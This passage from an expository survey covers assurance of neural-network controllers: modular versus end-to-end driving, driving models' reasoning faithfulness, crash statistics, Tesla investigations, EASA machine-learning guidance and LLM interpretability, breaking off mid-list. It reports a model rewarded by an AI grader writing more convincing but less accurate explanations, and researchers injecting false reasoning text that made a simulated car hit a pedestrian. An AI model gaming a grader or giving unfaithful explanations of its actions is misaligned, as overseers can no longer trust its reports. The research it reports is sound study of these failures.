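A *modular stack* divides driving among separate modules. A perception module turns camera and radar signals into a list of objects, such as "cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving right at 4 metres per second". A prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module works out the steering and braking. Some of these modules may be neural networks, but engineers decide what passes between them. An *end-to-end* network takes in sensor data and puts out a path or a steering command. Training adjusts all its weights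 together, and engineers do not specify any messages between its parts.

The modular stack gives engineers three records to inspect:

- The object list. They can compare it with labelled images and count the cyclists it leaves out.
- The predictions. They can wait a few seconds and measure how far each forecast was from what the cyclist did.
- The plan. They can check, before the car moves, whether the path runs into an object or breaks a traffic rule.

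After a crash, engineers can also use these records to locate the fault. If the cyclist was missing from the object list, they should repair the perception module, not the planner. A fully end-to-end network produces none of these records, only internal numbers with no agreed meaning. Engineers also lose the usual basis for run-time assurance, because a monitor that brakes for obstacles needs their positions.

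Developers accept these losses partly because errors build up at the interfaces between separate modules. Suppose a perception module gives a 40% chance that a dim shape is a cyclist, but its designers set it to report only objects above 50%. The planner then plans correctly for an empty road. Interfaces also discard information. If the message contains only an object's type, position and speed, it omits that the cyclist is looking over her shoulder and may be about to turn. Engineers can add items to the message, but only those they think of. An end-to-end network can use the glance even if no engineer thought to include it. It can just as easily come to rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training, as the invented face scanner at city hall relied on the lighting.

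### From a steering angle to a whole journey

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained at the chip maker NVIDIA to turn the pixels from one front-facing camera directly into steering commands. The only training signal was a human driver's steering, but the network learned to detect useful features of the road that nobody had labelled. Bojarski and colleagues expected this approach to perform better than one with separate lane detection, path planning and control, because training would improve the system as a whole instead of its performance on intermediate goals that people had chosen.

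The steering command was 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so a bend with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02 and a straight road gives zero. Recordings of careful driving contain few examples of a car drifting out of its lane. The engineers therefore added images altered to show the road from off-centre positions, each paired with a command that would steer the car back.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) describes the network's nine layers. The first adjusts the image, the next five extract features, and the designers meant the last three to act as a steering controller. But training end to end leaves no hard boundary between extracting features and steering. In the 19-neuron lane-keeper, by contrast, the designers set a fixed boundary, where 32 features pass from the layers that extract them to the controller.

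Tesla applied end-to-end training to city driving in version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in 2024. The company claimed in its release notes that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla has not published the network, so outsiders cannot check this claim. Drivers must still supervise the system.

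Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has chosen a design between the two. In a December 2025 post, it described parts that pass learned numerical signals to one another, so training can adjust them together. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in readable form, and a separate layer checks each proposed path. This restores the object list, which a monitor can use. But the path may also depend on the learned signals, so a correct object list does not prove that the car is using it.

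Other developers train the network to put its reasoning into words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA system in which a language model receives camera images and generates a short explanation of a driving decision. A second network, the *trajectory decoder*, then produces a path for the next six seconds. Generating the explanation, about 40 words or word fragments, takes 70 milliseconds of the system's 99-millisecond running time. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the version that generated explanations left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version that only produced paths. Its rate of close encounters with other road users was 3%, compared with 4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

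### Whether the reasoning causes the steering

In Alpamayo, the path doesn't have to follow from the written explanation, which makes the explanation less useful for inspecting the system. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the trajectory decoder has access to the language model's processed images as well as its text. The system could therefore choose a path based on the images and produce a plausible explanation alongside it.

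While training a driving system, NVIDIA's engineers measured how consistently the manoeuvre described in its explanations matched the car's path. A small version of the system scored 0.62 out of 1. When they rewarded it for explanations that another AI model judged to be good, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. The explanations had become more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85.

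A system's text can agree with its planned path without influencing it, because both could come from the same images. Testing whether the text matters requires changing it and leaving everything else the same. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator. One of the systems they tested, ORION, produced text that agreed with its actions at least 74% of the time in every kind of scene. They found that the text affected ORION's driving regardless of its meaning. When they took a passage that ORION had generated before braking and inserted it on an empty road, the planned path became 0.44 metres shorter on average over three seconds. A nonsensical shuffle of the same words shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

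A later version of NVIDIA's system, Alpamayo 1.5, did respond to the meaning of its explanatory text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted false text about a car ahead on an empty road, it travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. They then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when they did not change its text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A stronger link between text and action makes the explanation more informative, but it also means that a mistaken explanation can cause a crash. The simulator probably exaggerated the text's influence, because its images differed from the real footage on which NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo.

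Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real traffic and found a weaker effect. They changed each decision (for example, "nudge left" became "nudge right") and subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it. Changing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. For ORION and another system, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had a much larger effect than changing its meaning.

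Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the path. When Alpamayo 1.5's text gave a direction, the car went that way in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as if the direction had been chosen by coin toss. This test may be too harsh, because they judged the direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges right around a truck can still end up further left if the road bends that way. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from one set of recordings, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. The two probably matched because both were based on the same images and driving instructions.

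When the experimenters erased an object that the text had mentioned, such as a stopped truck, the new text no longer referred to it. So the explanations depend on the scene, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. The middle requirement would need people to predict the car's behaviour from such text, which they can't reliably do at present.

Developers can try to train a model so that its written reasoning is more closely connected to its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training on about 100,000 driving scenes with a reward for reasoning that a learned critic judged faithful. This may help, but a system could learn to satisfy the critic without becoming more faithful, so experimenters would still need to alter the reasoning text and measure what the car does.

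### An argument for keeping the parts

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue that decomposition can greatly reduce the amount of data developers need. They work for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, and wrote the paper in the same month that NVIDIA's engineers published theirs.

Driving networks trained end to end pose a problem familiar from flight software. Developers who know only a system's inputs and outputs need an enormous amount of testing to show that its failures are rare enough.

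When a driving system has separate parts, developers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by combining several easier measurements. A car might hit another vehicle only if three things happen at once: a vehicle is in a dangerous position, the camera system misses it, and so does the radar system. If each happens independently once in 1,000 situations, all three coincide once in a billion. Developers could measure each rate with perhaps a hundred thousand examples, even though they might never see all three together.

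Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't require complete independence. If z₁, …, z_T are the events that must coincide, they assume that earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely. Then

P(all T events) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

If c is 1.1 and each of three events has a probability of one in a million, the result is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Each further safeguard multiplies the improvement but needs hardly any more data, which is why an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples. Their proof covers the data needed to show that a system is good enough. They say only that training an end-to-end system is likely to take still more.

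The argument depends heavily on c being small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason that a vehicle directly ahead is easier to detect than one elsewhere in the picture, so danger should not make a miss more likely. That is sensible for a clear day, but heavy spray from a lorry could blind the camera and weaken the radar at the same time. If the radar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses, instead of one in 1,000, the combined failure rate is a hundred times higher. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can also fail together. Measuring c directly could require the long test that the method was meant to avoid.

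They also assume that the car almost never fails while every module is working properly, and compare such failures to a tyre exploding. The accidents in the FAA-sponsored survey suggest that this assumption is optimistic, because the downstream components typically reacted as specified.

Later theoretical work compares learning from final answers with learning from every intermediate step. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples needed to learn from final answers grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and for some problems it grows that fast. If the training data include the steps, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers can require an impractical amount of computation even when each step is simple. But *A Theory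 of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs problems in which learning the final answer is easier than learning the steps, because different intermediate rules lead to the same answer.

These results concern programs that apply one learned step repeatedly, so they neither confirm nor refute the argument about cars. They do suggest that labelled intermediate steps often reduce the data needed, though not necessarily exponentially.

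### Miles driven in place of analysis

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/T rule to roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing or suffering about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its operator would need

ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The answer changes with the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would require between 272 and 214 million miles.

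Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the required distance is now within reach. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but national death rates also include crashes involving blameless drivers. If that death counts as a failure, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software and cars, so the miles do not all test the same system.

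Another approach is to run selected test cases instead of accumulating miles. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes 118 cases of 15 seconds each, weighted to estimate an accident rate on real roads. If the cases were an ordinary random sample, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.5% per case, so any stronger conclusion depends on the weights being right.

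Researchers can reach conclusions sooner by counting injuries, which are much more common than deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists other reductions from the study, including 92% for pedestrian crashes and 85% for suspected serious injuries.

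Estimates for serious-injury crashes are less precise because the counts are small. Suppose a fleet has three such crashes over a distance where the human rate predicts 20, an 85% reduction. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance could have three by chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 56% to 97%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver aids.

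The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. According to Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The smaller difference there may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

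Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less than human drivers where they operate. They can't establish how the cars would perform outside their operational design domain, or whether the next software update will be as safe. They also provide little evidence about fully end-to-end driving, because Waymo's system keeps structured outputs and a separate check on its paths.

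*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This requires no mileage figures, so the paper can cover every driverless operator that reports crashes to the American government. But the comparison can't show whether one fleet crashes more often than another, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

### What authorities ask for

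In January 2026, a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved the text of a regulation on automated driving systems. Under this text, a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety, present a safety case, and let authorities test the vehicle on tracks and public roads. It must also monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems. Monitoring is necessary because no new model can drive hundreds of millions of miles before approval.

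A manufacturer can meet these requirements with an end-to-end network. To support the claim that its car yields at pedestrian crossings, for example, it could offer simulations, track tests and records from the fleet. The manufacturer has to describe the system and its hazards, but the regulation does not require anyone to explain how the network's weights produce a particular path.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate vehicles afterwards and seek a recall. In October 2024, it began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles sun glare, fog and dust. *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (Infostart, March 2026) reported that the agency had moved to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall.

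Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla designed the system to warn the driver when its cameras cannot see well enough, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the problem or give a warning until immediately before impact. A later software update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden further crashes.

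In other crashes that came to light through Tesla's answers, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Investigators could establish this only from some record of what the system had detected, and a fully end-to-end network need not produce such a record.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations after 58 reports of cars running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road and similar behaviour (Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In July 2026, Campbell reported that federal accident investigators had found that the driver in another, fatal crash had overridden the system (*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). NHTSA was also investigating that crash.

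NHTSA's published findings on visibility concern what the cars did, what their cameras could detect and when drivers received a warning. In them, NHTSA does not ask for an account of the network's internal computations. It may have asked Tesla for more in private, but this is hard to check from the public record. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

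## European aviation rules for machine learning

Road authorities mostly judge a driving network by how the car behaves, but aviation regulators approve equipment before it enters service, so they must decide in advance what a manufacturer has to show about a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on this in December 2021 and is now turning it into rules.

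Earlier that year SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had described the central difficulty. Standards such as DO-178C require engineers to trace every requirement to code, but no line of code in a trained network implements a requirement. According to EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the first job of its AI working group was to set out concerns about existing industry standards.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones. It therefore keeps conventional requirements for the aircraft and its systems, and asks for different evidence about the learned component.

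### Authority and criticality

EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), classifies systems by how much authority they have:

- Level 1: the system supplies information or advice, and a person decides and acts.
- Level 2: the system may choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees all of them and can override any of them. For example, it might manage the aircraft's speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim.
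- Level 3: the system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely or is not involved at all.

The same network can be used at any of these levels. For example, a network like those in ACAS Xu advises a drone to turn left or right when another aircraft approaches. If a remote pilot reads the advisory and flies the turn, the system is at Level 1. If the drone turns by itself while the pilot watches, the system is at Level 2, and if nobody is watching, it is at Level 3. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would close a gap of 60,760 feet in about 25 seconds, so even an attentive pilot would have little time to reject the network's advice.

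EASA's second consideration is how much harm a failure could do. It uses assurance levels that run downwards from A, for the most critical items. It will initially accept *supervised learning*, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, only at Level C or below. For *unsupervised learning*, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is Level D. EASA explains that it has little experience with its own guidance and that there are not yet accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

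A collision-avoidance network would probably fail this test, because a wrong turn could destroy two aircraft. In conventional systems, manufacturers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one item by adding an independent backup. The concept paper appears to rule this out for machine learning, since it forbids lowering the level for items within the learned part of a system. A checked override might therefore make the drone safer without making the network easier to approve.

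### From a V to a W

The network is still a good example for the remaining steps because it has only a few inputs, all with clear meanings.

Aviation engineers often draw development as a V. On the way down they break requirements into smaller ones, and on the way up they test progressively larger pieces. EASA turns the V into a W by inserting the training of the model. In outline, the manufacturer must:

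1. Write requirements for the network and the ordinary software around it, including its operational design domain (ODD).
2. Collect, label and check the data, then divide them into three independent sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model on the first set, using the second to compare versions.
4. Check the trained model on the test set.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check the converted version on the test set.
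6. Verify that the finished component meets the requirements from step 1.

The fifth step is necessary because conversion can change the model, for instance by rounding its weights.

EASA calls the evidence from this process *learning assurance*. As with conventional development assurance, the manufacturer has to show that it has found and corrected errors, but here the errors are in the data and the training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) also builds on the W-shaped process and on precise descriptions of the conditions of use.

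EASA distinguishes between the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the operational domain, and the more detailed ODD for the network and its surrounding software. One objective tells applicants to "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD". For the drone, a manufacturer might start with the network's five inputs:

| Parameter | Possible range | Width of one slice if divided into 20 |
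|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 3,038 ft |
| Direction of the intruder | −180° to 180° | 18° |
| Heading of the intruder | −180° to 180° | 18° |
| Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 55 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 60 ft/s |

The permitted range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the manufacturer might allow the highest speeds only above a certain altitude. Specialists then have to check whether the list is complete, and the finished system must monitor whether it is still inside the ODD.

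The five inputs don't fully describe an encounter, so the manufacturer also has to state how sharply the intruder may turn and whether there may be two intruders at once. A monitor can easily detect a distance or speed that is out of range, but not that the intruder is about to turn more sharply than the manufacturer stated.

### Whether there are enough data

The concept paper requires manufacturers to record where the data came from, how people labelled them and how the data were protected from corruption. The data must also be *complete*, meaning that they cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), and *representative*, meaning that they reflect its conditions in the right proportions.

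As one check for completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each. With 20 slices per input, the drone's ODD has 20⁵ = 3.2 million boxes, or 144 million for a set of 45 networks. This number is manageable here because the table that the networks imitate can supply the right answer for any situation. But a slice of distance is more than 3,000 feet wide, so an intruder 500 feet away falls in the same box as one 3,000 feet away, even though the two may need different advisories. Halving the width of every slice would multiply the number of boxes by 32.

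The method does not work for camera images. Even if each of the 60,000 numbers in a small colour image could only be "dark" or "light", there would be 2^60,000 boxes. Engineers can instead count images by summary measures such as brightness, blur or weather, but EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background. It also suggests using a second program to estimate whether a set of images resembles those from the ODD. If that program is a neural network, somebody has to verify it too. A research project commissioned to find better methods concluded that each assessment of completeness needs its own combination of tools, and usually a lot of expert judgement.

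Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A data set with the same number of examples in every box contains far more close encounters than real airspace does, while one that reproduces real traffic contains very few of the close encounters the system is meant to handle. The manufacturer can weight the examples to correct the proportions, but only if it knows how often each kind of encounter happens.

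Some data preparation can prevent specific faults, such as the jump in an intruder's direction from −180 to +180 degrees that Bak and Tran suspected of causing a collision. EASA asks applicants to document how they transform their data before training, and gives the example of converting latitudes and longitudes into three-dimensional coordinates. The drone's designers could similarly replace the angle with its sine and cosine, so that −179.9 and +179.9 degrees become almost the same pair of numbers. An engineer could spot the jump and fix it without understanding any of the weights.

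### What a claim about generalisation can support

A model *generalises* if it performs about as well in new situations as in those used to develop it. EASA wants applicants to derive a numerical limit on how much worse it might do.

Suppose a manufacturer tests the network on n situations drawn independently from real encounters, and counts how often its advisory disagrees with the table. A standard result in statistics (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives, with 95% confidence,

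true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n).

For a million situations, the last term is about 0.0012, so the true rate is at most 0.12 percentage points above the measured one. If there were no errors, the 3/n rule gives a better bound of three in a million.

The bound is much weaker if the manufacturer reuses the training data, because training chose the network for its good performance on those examples. If training could have produced any of M networks, the simplest correction is to replace ln 20 with ln 20 + ln M. A network with the dimensions of those in ACAS Xu has 13,305 adjustable numbers. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, M is 2^(32 × 13,305), and the last term rises from 0.0012 to 0.38. The bound then allows an error rate of 38% even for a network that made no mistakes in training. Statisticians have tighter bounds for some models, but the calculation shows why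 EASA insists on a separate test set.

A good bound applies only if the test situations come from the same distribution as the real ones. It also gives an average over that distribution, so it cannot rule out a dangerous group of rare situations. An advisory that disagrees with the table may be harmless, and one that agrees may still lead to a collision if the table is wrong.

### Explanations for pilots and for engineers

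EASA defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information", in appropriate detail and at the appropriate time, about how an application produces its results. It distinguishes two kinds of explainability according to who needs the explanation.

*Operational explainability* is for the system's users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They need to anticipate what the system will do and to understand its actions and recommendations in time to respond. The drone's remote pilot might see "Strong right: traffic ahead, 20 seconds" rather than the outputs of 300 units, which would be useless to them.

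*Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who have more time and need more detail. EASA wants them to be able to establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, and to find the conditions in which it performs badly. After a near collision, an investigator would want the recorded inputs, the five scores and the exact version of the network. The investigator could then change one input at a time to see what alters the advisory. The guidance therefore also covers recording data in flight.

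None of this amounts to the strong requirement. Learning assurance is close to the weak one, since the manufacturer must show that the model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust, whatever its mechanism. The definition of explainability goes further and resembles the middle requirement, because someone who knows the causal relationships between inputs and outputs, and can anticipate the system's behaviour, has at least part of what is needed to make the input-output policy analysable. But EASA asks for information about how results arise, while meeting the middle requirement takes enough understanding to predict them.

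EASA says that learning assurance should open the black box "as much as practicable", and a separate part of its framework deals with the risk that remains when the box cannot be opened far enough to satisfy every objective. In practice this combines the weak requirement with a duty to explain as much as possible. The ordinary hardware and software around the network must still meet existing standards, so the chain of readable requirements and code is interrupted only at the learned component.

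### What the rules exclude, and where they stand

Issue 02 covers only models whose weights stay frozen after approval, so NASA's F-15 networks, which learned in flight, would be outside its scope. It also excludes reinforcement learning. A network trained to imitate the ACAS Xu table is within scope because its training is supervised, but a network with the same weights produced by reinforcement learning would be excluded. The distinction makes sense for guidance that relies heavily on labelled data, but it has little to do with how hard the finished network is to understand.

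EASA published Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems.

The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains general specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for this work, says the work will build on Issue 02. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The second proposal is meant to fit the general specifications into the separate rules for areas such as airworthiness, drones and air traffic control. The mandate lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that may need amending.

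According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal had closed by September 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Manufacturers can already use the concept paper to plan a project, but meeting it does not guarantee approval. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

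The industry standard, which SAE and EUROCAE are writing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also late. It would give manufacturers a detailed process to follow, as DO-178C does for conventional software. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

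The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes comparable duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, organisations that use such a system must be able to interpret its output and must receive instructions that describe its capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, guard against trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. Neither article requires an explanation of the model's weights. An amending law postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties reach aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when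 it makes rules under the EU's basic aviation law. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet these duties mainly through EASA's specifications and on EASA's timetable.

### Rare failures

A data set can have examples in every box while the network fails somewhere between those examples. Suppose the drone's network gives a wrong advisory in only one region, a tenth of a slice wide in each of the five dimensions. The region occupies one part in 320 billion of the ODD. If testers pick a million situations uniformly at random from the ODD, the chance that any of them falls in the region is about 1 in 320,000. Real encounters could reach it much more often, because the network's own commands help determine which situation comes next.

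The ban on Levels A and B largely answers this by keeping machine learning to functions where ordinary statistical evidence is still feasible. At Level C, 300,000 failure-free hours of realistic testing can support the permitted failure rate. For networks with few inputs, a manufacturer could add a formal proof, which covers inputs that fall between the examples.

EASA says it will reconsider the limit as experience grows, but ordinary service will provide that experience slowly. To support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet would have to fly 30 million hours without a relevant failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take ten years, during which the manufacturer could not change the network without weakening the evidence. If EASA raises the limit sooner, it will have to rely on evidence other than flying hours, such as proofs or a better understanding of how the network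 works.

### Explanations that mislead

A simple program that reads the same radar data as the network could produce the drone's message, "Strong right: traffic ahead, 20 seconds". The message might be true even if the network advised the turn for another reason, such as its tendency to repeat its last advisory. NVIDIA's driving systems had a similar weakness because their written reasoning did not reliably determine the path.

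EASA's definition requires explanations to be reliable. Engineers can test an explanation by changing the cause it gives and checking whether the output changes. The manufacturer must also submit the test results and the data, so engineers do not have to rely on the explanation alone.

A pilot in flight can't run such experiments. At Level 1, the person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and a fluent but wrong explanation makes that harder. EASA recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. One finalist in a 2026 EASA competition was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options. According to AVweb, its maker says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that it intends the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning. An unfaithful explanation from such a product is a safety problem even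 if the advice tests well, so EASA would have good reason to demand evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Safer systems that cannot get approval

Strict rules can also lead to deaths if they keep out equipment that is better than what aircraft have now. Pilots of many small aeroplanes rely on their eyes to spot other traffic. Suppose that pilots in some fleet fail to see another aircraft in time on 100 occasions a year, and that a camera network would catch 80 of these and miss 20. Each year spent gathering evidence about the network would allow 80 dangerous encounters that it could have prevented.

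EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities accepts that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, sometimes in ways that conventional methods could not. It calls for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. The camera network could enter service as a Level 1 aid, with lighter requirements, as long as pilots continue to look out of the window. If they come to depend on the camera and look outside less, they may miss some of the aircraft that it misses. The concept paper therefore tells applicants to assess whether users will lose their skills and to train them accordingly.

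The argument for allowing a better system is harder to rebut when no person can serve as the fallback. An adaptive controller might save a damaged aircraft when neither the pilot nor the conventional controls can, but EASA's guidance excludes all learning in operation. The F-15 flights give some support to both sides, because the networks made precise flying worse before they were redesigned and better afterward.

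## Language models that act through tools

EASA's guidance suits a model that does one job under stated conditions. The developers of a large language model usually cannot list every job it will do or all the conditions it will work under. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If its developer connects it to software that executes some of what it writes, it can also run programs, send messages or direct a robot.

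### Text as measurement and action

Suppose the owner of an apartment block puts a language model in charge of the heating. Every ten minutes, a program sends it the thermometer readings, the weather forecast and any messages from tenants. The model writes a command such as "set flat 12 to 20 °C", and the program adjusts the furnace. The next readings depend on that command, so the model is the controller in a closed loop. A model that repairs software is also a controller, because it edits code, runs it, and reads the error message before the next edit. A model that directs a robot may choose steps such as "pick up the cup" and leave the motors to a conventional controller.

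Unlike a thermostat, this controller can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. If a tenant writes that her aunt arrives on Friday and feels the cold, the model may warm the spare room that day.

The owner can no longer use most of the methods that worked for smaller controllers. The analysis of the collision-avoidance networks relied on equations for the motion of both aircraft. Nobody has equations for how a tenant will answer a message or what a website will display tomorrow, so reachability analysis cannot be used. The owner can still specify a temperature range and install a cut-out that enforces it, but no one can write a complete list of the messages the model must not send, such as a promise to reduce a tenant's rent.

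Testing covers even less of a language model's possible inputs than of a thermostat's. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5,000 different messages of 1,000 tokens, while a thermostat with ten sensors has about 10^24 possible inputs. Large language models also have many billions of weights, far too many for anyone to review one by one. The main hope of understanding them is to study their internal features.

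### From neurons to features

A typical language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises these lists layer by layer. If H_k stands for all the lists after layer k, then

H′_k = H_{k−1} + Attention_k(H_{k−1}),

H_k = H′_k + MLP_k(H′_k).

Attention moves information from one token's list to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a set of neurons that processes each token's list separately.

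Most of these neurons are hard to label because each responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, four neurons form six pairs, so if each pair represents one concept, the four neurons represent six concepts and each neuron is involved in three.

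Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, try to separate the concepts again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, that learns to imitate the MLPs. It has far more units than the MLPs have neurons, but only a few are active at once. These units are the *features*. In layer k their activities are

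a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k),

where x_k is the list entering the layer, E_k is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU outputs zero for anything below a threshold. The imitation of the MLP's output y_k adds up contributions from the features in this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_k = D_{1→k} a_1 + … + D_{k→k} a_k.

Training adjusts the tables E and D to reduce the sum of the squared difference between ŷ_k and y_k and a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. People label a feature by reading text passages that activate it.

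### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It correctly outputs "Austin". It could have reached this answer by way of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers built an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which. The method works as follows:

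1. Run the model on the sentence and record the active features.
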